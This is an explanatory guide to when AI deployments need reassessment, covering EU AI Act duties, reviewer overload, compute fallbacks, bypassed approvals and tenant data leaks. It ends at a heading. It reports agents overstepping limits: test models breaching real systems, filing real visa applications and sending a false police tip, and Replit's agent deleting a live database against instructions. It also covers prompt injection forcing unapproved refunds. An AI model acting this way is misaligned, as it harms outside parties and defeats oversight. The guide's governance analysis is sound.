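A medical study shows how far performance can fall in a new setting. The US software company Epic supplied hospitals with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three US health systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital.

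The researchers compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan figure was 0.63. At the alarm threshold the researchers chose from Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

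The study does not show that Michigan's patients caused the whole drop. The result also depends on how researchers define sepsis and when they consider it to have begun, and Epic may have made different choices. Whatever the cause, the hospital's staff would not get the reported accuracy, even though the country, language and purpose were the same.

A hospital could discover this by running the model on past patients' records before relying on it. The support-agent firm can test its agent in Spanish before launch, but it needs enough test conversations. Suppose the agent gives unacceptable answers in 2 per cent of English conversations, and the firm wants to be 95 per cent confident that the Spanish rate is below 5 per cent.

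| Spanish test conversations | Most errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40% |
| 300 | 8 | 85% |

With 100 conversations, the firm would reject a good agent more than half the time. It could allow more errors in the test, but then it would no longer have the confidence it wanted.

Monitoring after launch also needs separate figures for Spain. If Spanish shoppers account for 5 per cent of conversations and their error rate is 6 per cent, the overall rate rises only from 2 to 2.2 per cent. An alarm on the overall rate would probably not go off, even though Spanish shoppers would be getting bad answers three times as often as other shoppers.

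### When a new use makes a system high-risk

Under EU law, a company can take on a provider's duties by changing what a system is used for, even if the software stays the same. Article 25(1)(c), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, covers systems that are not high-risk and are already on the market or in use. Anyone who changes such a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Substantial modification under Article 3(23), by contrast, applies to a system that already has a conformity assessment.

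If a tenant started using the support agent to decide which shoppers may pay in instalments, the tenant would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, because the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The system would need a conformity assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

CERRE's clearest example is a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on top of it. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist. The company has turned a general system into a recruitment system, so it becomes the provider.

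Some systems on the list can be exempt from high-risk status. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) summarises the four exemptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to finished human work, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparation for an assessment. None of them applies to a system that profiles people. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, although it can help to show that the system's task is only preparatory.

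### A general assistant in the HR department

CERRE then considers a harder recruitment case, in which a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees, including HR. Recruiters still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers.

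The draft guidelines help to sort the tasks, though they are not binding:

| Task | Probable position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Converting CVs to one format | Preparatory, so exempt |
| Summarising a CV | Depends on whether the summary affects who reaches the shortlist |
| Comparing candidates with the job's requirements | High-risk, because it evaluates them |
| Producing a shortlist | High-risk, even if a recruiter can overrule it |

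Who is responsible depends on both the assistant's tasks and how the vendor described it. Under the European Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes recruitment. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly advertise HR uses.

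If the vendor's marketing made the assistant high-risk, the vendor is already its provider and the employer may be only a deployer. If the vendor clearly excluded high-risk uses and the employer went ahead, Article 25(1)(c) can make the employer the provider. The employer would then have the least help, because the first provider's duty to assist a new one does not apply if the first provider clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one. An employer should therefore read the vendor's exclusions before its recruiters start using the assistant.

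It is also unclear when a habit becomes a new purpose. An HR director who tells every recruiter to compare candidates with the assistant has changed its purpose more clearly than one recruiter who tries it once, though the risk to an individual applicant may be the same. The company can require reassessment when HR creates its first comparison template, rather than wait for a court to settle the question. It can then approve comparisons with tests and conditions, or prohibit them.

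### An agent that drifts into recruitment

Article 25(1)(c) works less well when nobody chose the new use. In another CERRE example, the provider of a general assistant enables it to plan and use outside tools. A company then connects the assistant to systems across the organisation, and the assistant begins to carry out tasks that contribute to a high-risk purpose, although no one deployed it for that.

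For example, a manager might ask such an agent to clear a backlog in a shared inbox. The inbox contains job applications, and the agent sends rejections to applicants who lack a certificate. Filtering applicants is a high-risk use, but the provider did not intend the agent for recruitment, and the company did not knowingly give it that purpose.

The draft guidelines would assess linked agents as one system where their combined actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. This would stop a company from avoiding the rules by splitting a recruitment tool into harmless-looking parts, but it does not resolve cases where nobody intended the agents for recruitment. CERRE asks the Commission to explain how to divide responsibility in such cases between the agent's provider and the company that runs it.

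The company can still detect most drift of this kind, because an agent needs access to data and permission to act. It can treat access to applicants' files, staff records or credit histories as a trigger for reassessment, even if the task is labelled as administration. It can also require approval before the agent sends a rejection. These measures can miss some cases, since a shared inbox may contain unexpected applications, so someone should also regularly compare a sample of the agent's actions with the list of high-risk uses.

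### Updating a fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers of high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It exempts systems intended for critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services. CERRE's retailer would not need such an assessment for its recruitment tool, but a private hospital using the same tool probably would.

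The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of these elements has changed or is out of date:

- the process in which it uses the system
- how long and how often it uses the system
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- human oversight
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how it handles complaints

Suppose a city uses a high-risk system to help decide who receives housing benefit, and its assessment covers pensioners. If the city extends the system to students, it must update the assessment because the affected groups have changed. Students move house more often and may have irregular incomes, so the city probably needs to rewrite the description of the risks too. It would also have to update the assessment if it started running the system every week instead of once a year.

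The duty requires less than a full reassessment. It depends on what the deployer "considers" to have changed, and the deployer has to update information but not decide again whether to continue. The deployer must notify the authority of its assessment results, but the article does not expressly require a second notification after an update. A deployer could therefore comply by editing a document without changing how it uses the system. An organisation that wants the update to inform any decision about continuing should send it to the person who approved the deployment.

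### Approving an expansion in advance

There is a strong objection to reassessing every expansion. If a full review takes 15 working days and the support-agent firm wants to enter ten EU countries, separate reviews would take 150 working days and repeat much of the same work. Staff would also have a reason to describe a new market as part of an old one to avoid a review. Article 27 allows for less repetition by letting a deployer rely on earlier assessments in similar cases.

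The alternative is an envelope, a set of limits within which the organisation may expand after passing checks fixed in advance. If the firm spent 25 days approving the envelope and three days checking each country, the ten launches would take 55 days instead of 150. The envelope might look like this:

- **Inside it:** adult shoppers in EU countries, ordinary retail goods, the existing refund tool and limit.
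- **Before each launch:** a lawyer checks national consumer law, the notices are in the local language, and the agent makes no more than eight errors in 300 test conversations.
- **Outside it:** children, medicines, credit decisions, recruitment and countries outside the EU.

This is similar to the change plans for medical devices, except that the software stays fixed and its surroundings change. It works well for expansions that resemble one another and have modest consequences. But it works poorly for expansions to children or credit decisions, because the main question there is whether the firm should offer the service at all, and the firm can't decide that from a test score.

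An approved scope defined only by territory would be too broad. "US hospitals" would have included Michigan, where the sepsis model missed most cases, so each new setting needs its own test. A broad scope also creates a legal risk in the EU, where a vague description of a system's purpose may cover high-risk uses. The firm therefore has to state the excluded uses in its contracts and advertising as well as in its internal approval.

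If the agent fails its Spanish test, the firm should not launch in Spain until it has fixed the problem and retested the agent. It should also reconsider the envelope, because the approver had assumed that an agent that worked in English would usually work in other languages, and the other nine launches depend on that assumption.

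## When does a shortage of reviewers or computing capacity call for reassessment?

A shortage of reviewers or computing capacity calls for reassessment if it persists, keeps recurring, or leaves the organisation no way to cope except by weakening a safeguard. Approval of a system often depends on people checking outputs within a set time, or on a particular model and its filters being fully available. A shortage can remove those safeguards while the system still appears to work. For example, customers may still get answers and refunds while reviewers only glance at cases they used to read, or while a smaller model writes the replies.

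### The reviewers' queue

The support-agent firm's approval was based on 40 flagged cases an hour, and its five reviewers can finish at most 50. Waits become long well before the load reaches 50 an hour, because cases arrive irregularly and reviewers cannot use quiet periods to work on cases that have not yet arrived.

The standard model for this situation is the M/M/5 queue. The first M, for "memoryless", means that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. The second means that review times vary randomly around their average, following an exponential distribution. The 5 is the number of reviewers. The model uses these symbols:

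- *λ* is the average number of cases that arrive in an hour (40)
- *μ* is the average number that one busy reviewer finishes in an hour (10)
- *c* is the number of reviewers (5)
- *a* = *λ* ÷ *μ* is the average number of reviewers who are busy (4)
- *ρ* = *λ* ÷ (*cμ*) is the utilisation, the share of reviewers' time in use (80 per cent)

The chance *P* that a new case has to wait, and the mean wait *W* in hours, are

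*S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + a^(c−1) ÷ (c−1)!*

*D = (a^c ÷ c!) ÷ (1 − ρ)*

*P = D ÷ (S + D)*

*W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)*

At 40 cases an hour, *S* is 34.3 and *D* is 42.7, so *P* is 0.55. Dividing *P* by the spare capacity of ten cases an hour gives 0.055 hours, or 3.3 minutes.

| Cases an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait | Cases that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 3.3 minutes | 5% |
| 44 | 88% | 7.2 minutes | 16% |
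| 46 | 92% | 12 minutes | 30% |
| 48 | 96% | 27 minutes | 55% |
| 52 | 104% | Grows without limit | Eventually nearly all |

If cases rise by 20 per cent, from 40 to 48 an hour, the wait becomes eight times as long. At 52 an hour, the backlog grows by about 16 cases in every eight-hour day. Reviewers can stop that growth only by spending less time on each case, and to return to 80 per cent utilisation they would have to cut the average review from 6 minutes to 4.6.

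### Setting the trigger below saturation

The firm can base its trigger for reassessment on how long it will let flagged cases wait. Suppose it wants no more than 20 per cent of them to wait over 15 minutes. At 88 per cent utilisation, 16 per cent wait that long, and at 90 per cent utilisation, 22 per cent do, so 88 per cent is a sensible limit.

The trigger also has to leave time to act. If flagged cases grow by 5 per cent a month, the load reaches 44 an hour after about two months and 50 after about four and a half. That gives the firm roughly eleven weeks to hire and train a sixth reviewer. A firm that needs longer should set the trigger lower.

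The load should be measured as a weekly average. If the true rate is 40 cases an hour, more than a quarter of hours will bring 44 or more by chance, but a working week averaging 44 or more an hour would be very unlikely.

Utilisation is a better trigger than the number of cases because it also rises when reviewers are absent. The original approval did not allow for even one absence. If one of the five reviewers is ill, the other four can finish only 40 cases an hour, so the approved load takes up all their time and the queue has no stable length.

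A model update can also cause a shortage of reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. If an update raised the support agent's flagged cases in the same proportion, 40 an hour would become 53, which is more than the team can handle. Testing before an update should therefore include counting the cases the new version sends to reviewers.

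The queue model assumes, perhaps wrongly, that reviewers are interchangeable, that all cases wait in one queue in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. It gives long-run averages, so a short peak may end before the wait reaches 27 minutes. If cases arrive in bursts, as when a help page breaks, waits will be longer than the table shows. Waits also depend on how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a reviewing team as a single server and find that the wait is proportional to (1 + *v*) ÷ 2, where *v* is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its mean. Compared with exponential review times, for which *v* is 1, the wait would roughly halve if every review took exactly six minutes and roughly double if a few very long cases raised *v* to 3.

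### When reviewers speed up

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers still take six minutes when the queue is long. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that as congestion rises, a reviewer who wants to minimise total costs should check fewer outputs and check them less thoroughly, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others.

In their model, reviewers find fewer errors with each extra minute of review. Suppose 10 per cent of flagged refunds are wrong and every two minutes of review halves the errors still unnoticed. At 40 cases an hour and six minutes each, 1.25 per cent of refunds remain wrong, or one missed error every two hours. At 52 cases an hour and 4.6 minutes each, 2 per cent remain wrong, or about one missed error an hour. A 30 per cent rise in load has doubled the missed errors. Some of them lead to complaints, which add to the queue.

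He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company roughly reached it ten months later. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

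This is good evidence that human review declines when output grows faster than the number of reviewers, but weaker evidence of harm. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and automated reviewers took over part of the work, so some of the shift away from human review may have been deliberate. The rates at which engineers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat, although those rates include only faults that somebody noticed.

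Experiments come closer to isolating the effect of haste. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them worse, because hurried experts moved further towards the wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found greater reliance on AI under time pressure, although the advice may have made up for some of the accuracy the experts lost by hurrying. A shortage of time may therefore do most damage when the AI is wrong and the human check is needed.

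Research on patent examiners, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), provides evidence from outside AI. Examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

Asking reviewers whether they are coping will not reveal much. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising AI agents often felt highly confident after missing a hidden defect. Those who found one tended to have spent longer on the task. An obvious failure made participants more careful only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

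### Measuring the quality of review

Because reviewers can keep the queue short by reading less, the firm needs a second trigger based on the quality of their work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. The firm would track how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or overrule. If the load exceeded the limit, the firm would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

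A fall in rejections may mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its work. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on review when they were tired or short of time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval has become a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings show. The firm is then running the agent unsupervised, though the approver accepted it on the basis that it would be supervised.

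Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by slipping known errors into their normal cases. Suppose the support-agent firm adds 20 wrong refunds a week, which it blocks from being paid, and its reviewers normally catch 90 per cent of them. If the firm reassesses whenever reviewers catch 15 or fewer in a week, chance alone will trigger a reassessment in about 4 per cent of weeks, or twice a year. If the true catch rate has fallen to 70 per cent, the test will trigger one in 76 per cent of weeks. The test takes two hours of reviewers' time a week.

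The quickest remedies for an overloaded queue can themselves require reassessment. The firm could cut the number of cases by raising the limit for automatic refunds from €100 to €150, but the approver accepted mistaken refunds only up to €100. Using a second AI to screen cases first would replace part of a human safeguard with an untested one. Holding refunds until the next morning is slower for shoppers but leaves the safeguard intact, so it suits a temporary shortage. (Reviews that someone skips on purpose are a separate problem, since more staff would not prevent them.)

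### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
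- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work, but the text doesn't define it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls one part of that context, the reviewers' caseload.

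Under Article 14, a provider can make the duty more definite by specifying oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions for a recruitment tool limited each reviewer to ten rejected applicants an hour, an employer that gave each reviewer thirty an hour would be breaking the instructions.

The Act does require two reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Both must be competent, and they must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except where the law treats this as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. If only one reviewer is on shift, the deployer has to wait for a second before acting on the match.

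A deployer must also suspend a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk. It is less clear whether this duty applies when the risk arises because the deployer no longer has enough staff to follow the instructions. These rules will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027, but not to the support agent.

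### Too little computing power

A provider whose servers are overloaded can turn customers away or serve each of them more cheaply. It has several ways to do the latter, and users may not notice any of them:

- It can send requests to a smaller model, which may handle routine questions well and fail on harder ones. The approval's test results belong to the model it replaced.
- It can store the model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), so that the same chips serve more people under the same model name.
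- It can shorten the model's reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. This saves time and computing power, mostly at the expense of difficult tasks.
- It can skip checks. A safety filter often runs as a separate program and may time out under load. Software that "fails open" then releases the reply unchecked, while software that "fails closed" holds it back.

If the support agent's filter fails and lets through 2 per cent of 10,000 refund requests a month, 200 go unchecked. Cuneo and colleagues describe a fictional bank that blocks all new payments when it loses a required payment control. They recommend testing capacity and outages before release, and warn that systems sharing computing resources may need a joint assessment. Without one, a surge in one product could disable another's filters.

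### Claude Code in spring 2026

A documented case involves one of these measures, though no established shortage. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies, but users found the agent less intelligent |
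| A bug in a change meant to speed up old sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The agent kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse code, with a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic's published explanation is two product decisions and a bug. The company made the first change because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. It denied speculation, reported by Fortune (2026), that it had deliberately weakened the model. Anthropic had already stated in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published after separate faults in 2025, that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load.

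Whatever the motive, the reasoning setting changed while the model stayed the same, so a deployer whose baseline recorded only the model's name would have missed it. Anthropic announced that change inside the product, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and early complaints looked like normal variation. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, because the changes were in the products built on top of it.

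### Approving the fallback in advance

The support-agent firm can avoid an emergency decision by testing a reduced service in advance. The baseline would then name the fallback model, the shortest permitted reasoning setting and the checks that must always run. Switching to the reduced service would be a change the baseline already covers, and the firm would have to decide whether to reassess only if the service went outside those limits.

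Suppose the main model gives unacceptable answers in 2 per cent of conversations and the fallback in 6 per cent, and the firm will accept 2.5 per cent overall. The fallback can then handle at most one conversation in eight. The firm should log which model wrote each answer and whether every filter finished. It should also look at busy periods separately, because the fallback's errors will cluster there. Even one refund paid without its filter should trigger a decision, since no approved mode allows it.

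The firm also has to decide how to handle refunds while the fallback is running. Holding them until the main model returns would make some shoppers wait. If the firm sent them all to the five reviewers, the shortage of computing power would also cause a shortage of reviewers.

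## What should follow a bypassed approval or access to another customer's data?

If an approval is bypassed or one customer's data is exposed to another, the organisation should immediately restrict the affected function and then reassess the system's governance, even if nobody has been harmed. The person who approved the system accepted its risks assuming that certain safeguards would hold. Once one has failed, their estimate of the risk is out of date, and the organisation has to find out how much the actual risk differs from it.

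### Why a harmless failure still counts

At the support-agent firm, a person must approve every refund over €100. This is an approval gate, a point at which a release or action must wait for an authorised decision. Suppose the agent proposes 300 such refunds a month, averaging €200, and 5 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones, the firm wrongly pays 1.5 refunds a month, or €300.

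Now suppose a fault lets a third of these refunds skip the gate. The 200 that still go through it produce one wrong payment a month, and the 100 that skip it produce five, so losses rise from €300 to €1,200 a month. But 95 per cent of the refunds that skipped the gate were correct, so the first bypass anyone notices will probably have done no damage. A firm that waited for a harmful bypass before acting would leave the gate broken until then.

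US government guidance takes the same view of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such an action counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the organisation. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

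The definition leaves out actions that an attacker directed, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a document. That makes sense for studying how models behave, but a firm's own triggers should include these actions. If a shopper's message tricked the support agent into paying €500 without approval, the gate would have failed just as badly as if the agent had acted unprompted.

### Three explanations for a failed control

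How much the firm has to review depends on why the control failed.

| Explanation | Example | How to recognise it | What to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off error | A tired reviewer approves the wrong case | The same case gets the right result on a second try | That case, and the error rate |
| Bad design | The gate covers card refunds but not store credit | The control works as specified, and the same kind of case passes every time | The design, and every past case of that kind |
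| Never worked | Engineers switched the gate on in the test version only | The logs contain no case that the control ever stopped | Everything since launch |

A single failure is stronger evidence against a control that has rarely faced a real test. Suppose the approver was 95 per cent sure that the gate stops 999 in 1,000 unapproved refunds, and allowed a 5 per cent chance that it stops only 900. If the gate fails on the first attempt, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower rate from 5 to 84 per cent. If it fails once in 100 attempts, the lower rate becomes very unlikely, because a gate that weak would have let about ten through. The firm therefore needs to log the attempts the gate stops as well as those it lets through.

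This reasoning suits controls that fail at random, as human reviewers do. But a software fault usually recurs under the same conditions, so one confirmed case is enough to show that the control needs repair.

A control was missing from the start when Anthropic tested the hacking abilities of its Claude models in environments built by an outside partner. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

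The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the four incidents in July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incidents as severe. The incidents occurred in tests with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, so they are weak evidence of how often released models do this. But they are a good guide to how far back a review should go. When a control has never worked, the review has to cover everything since someone last had evidence that it worked, and there may never have been such evidence.

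Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a separate one in UK government testing, to a failure of operational security and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Repairing the network settings would address only the security failure.

### When staff skip a release review

People skip reviews for ordinary reasons, such as a deadline or a change that looks trivial. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially disputed this, then confirmed it.

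If an engineer at the support-agent firm releases a new system prompt without review, the firm should return to the last approved version and then do the missing review. Even if the prompt turns out to be harmless, the firm also has to find out why its release software accepted an unreviewed prompt and whether it has accepted others. The firm could check for others in an afternoon by comparing its list of releases with its list of approvals.

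Some bypasses are legitimate. If the agent starts insulting shoppers at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to change the prompt without waiting for approval. The baseline can allow this if it names who may use the emergency route and requires a review by the next working day. Frequent use of that route, such as ten times a month, would probably mean that the normal review is too slow.

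### When an agent acts without permission

When an agent skips a required approval or opens another customer's data, the firm can't retrain or discipline it as it would an employee, so the firm has to find out whether anything other than the model's own judgement was in place to prevent this.

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications with the US State Department. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed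 none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic discovered the filings in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal, and the cases themselves as much less severe than the four hacking incidents. Both judgements seem fair, but the May application showed that the test relied on the model to stay inside the practice copy. If Anthropic had noticed that application at the time, it would have had about three months to change the test before the other 19 applications.

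*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company eventually cut live web access for internal evaluations, a remedy that did not depend on the model behaving better.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. This separation limits what the agent can reach, whether or not it follows instructions like Lemkin's.

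A technical control can fail too. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, summarised emails that customers had marked as confidential. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that those customers had data-loss rules in place to prevent this. Microsoft blamed a code fault affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and said that nobody had seen information they were not already entitled to see. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the fault affected, according to the trade publication TechInformed. A customer whose approval of Copilot relied on those rules therefore had to investigate for itself.

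The support-agent firm can apply both lessons to its refund gate. If the only safeguard is a system prompt instruction to ask before paying more than €100, a new model may follow it less reliably. The refund tool itself should reject any larger payment without a recorded approval, and the firm should test the tool by sending it payments it should reject.

### How tenants' data stay apart

When a shopper logs in, the support agent's software identifies the shopper's tenant from the login and attaches that tenant's identifier to every later request. Each component then returns only data with the same identifier, which keeps the tenants' data separate. The model should play no part in this separation, because it cannot be relied on to withhold information already in its input. To be safe, the design should keep other tenants' data out of that input.

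In older software, a programmer writes each database query and can check that it includes the customer identifier. An AI feature draws data from many more places. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) lists retrieved passages, memory entries, tool outputs, logs and past interactions among the inputs that can reach a running model. Each of these needs its own controls to keep customers' data separate.

| Component | How separation should work | What the AI feature adds |
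|---|---|---|
| Storage | Each record carries a tenant identifier, or each tenant has its own database | New copies of old records, made so that the model can search them |
| Retrieval | The search covers one tenant's documents only | Search by meaning, which may find another shop's page to be the closest match |
| Caches | A saved answer is reused only within one tenant | Reuse of answers to similar questions, such as "Where is my order?" |
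| Memory | Notes about a shopper stay with that shopper and tenant | Notes that last from one conversation to the next |
| Tools | Each tool runs with the permissions of the shopper who is asking | One powerful account that the agent uses for everybody |
| Logs | Staff and test systems see one tenant's conversations at a time | Full transcripts, kept to evaluate or train later versions |

Logs are easy to forget because shoppers never see them, but they contain what people typed, including details they weren't asked for. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* (2026) reports that chats and voice recordings from the AI customer service of Sears Home Services, a US repair business, became publicly accessible in early 2026.

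### Asana and tl;dv

Asana, which sells project management software, had a confirmed leak of data between customers in 2025. On 1 May it released a server that let customers connect their Asana data to outside AI applications through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A bug in the server could show one customer's information to other customers' users. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists project details, discussions and uploaded files among the data at risk. Each user's access limited what they could see.

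Asana found the bug on 4 June, after up to 34 days of exposure, then took the server offline and corrected the code. On 16 June, 12 days later, it told every customer that had used the server, according to UpGuard, a security company. The service was working again on 17 June, according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). Asana did not explain the coding error, as Lyons noted in The Register, so customers deciding whether to reconnect had to trust that the repair worked.

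A case from August 2026 shows that such a fault can be confined to one part of a database. Timewell, a software company, recounts a security researcher's findings about tl;dv, an AI service that takes notes in meetings. One of the ten containers in tl;dv's database had no separation between tenants, so other organisations could read more than 180,000 meeting records. The other nine were correctly protected. An auditor who checked three of the ten at random would have had a 70 per cent chance of missing the faulty one.

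Fixing the code does not remove data that have already spread. In September 2025, an update to Adobe Analytics, which is not an AI product, mixed some customers' data into other customers' reports. Adobe reversed the update the next day, but Aviatrix, a network-security company, reports that Adobe also had to advise customers to delete the affected data from their systems and backups. For an AI feature, the cleanup includes search indexes, saved answers and the agent's memory.

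### The 72-hour notice

Under the GDPR, a personal-data breach is a security failure, accidental or deliberate, that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An example is a bug that shows one shopper's name and address to another. A leak of a tenant's wholesale prices is not a personal-data breach, but a contract may require the firm to report it.

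The duties depend on each organisation's role:

- A processor, which handles data on someone else's behalf, must tell the controller "without undue delay". It cannot skip this because the breach looks minor.
- The controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It can send details in stages, and must give reasons if it is late.
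- If the risk to people is high, the controller must generally tell them too.
- The controller must keep a record of every breach, including those that it need not report.

Suppose the support agent shows a bookshop's customer an order from a pharmacy, and the firm, as the processor, confirms this at 10:00 on Monday. If the firm tells the pharmacy, which is the controller of the exposed order, at 15:00, the pharmacy counts as aware from then under European regulators' guidance, and its 72 hours end at 15:00 on Thursday. A pharmacy order may reveal an illness, so the risk could be high, and the pharmacy may also have to tell the person who placed it. The risk might be lower if the exposed order came from the bookshop and showed only which novels someone had bought.

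In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high.

The notification period starts when a firm becomes aware of a leak, so poor monitoring delays the duty to notify. Asana's bug existed for over a month before the company knew of it. Another of Anthropic's test models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of that delay came before detection, when a notification deadline of this type would not yet have started. A firm should therefore set a target for how quickly it detects a leak, as well as meeting the legal deadline.

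### What should restrict the support agent at once

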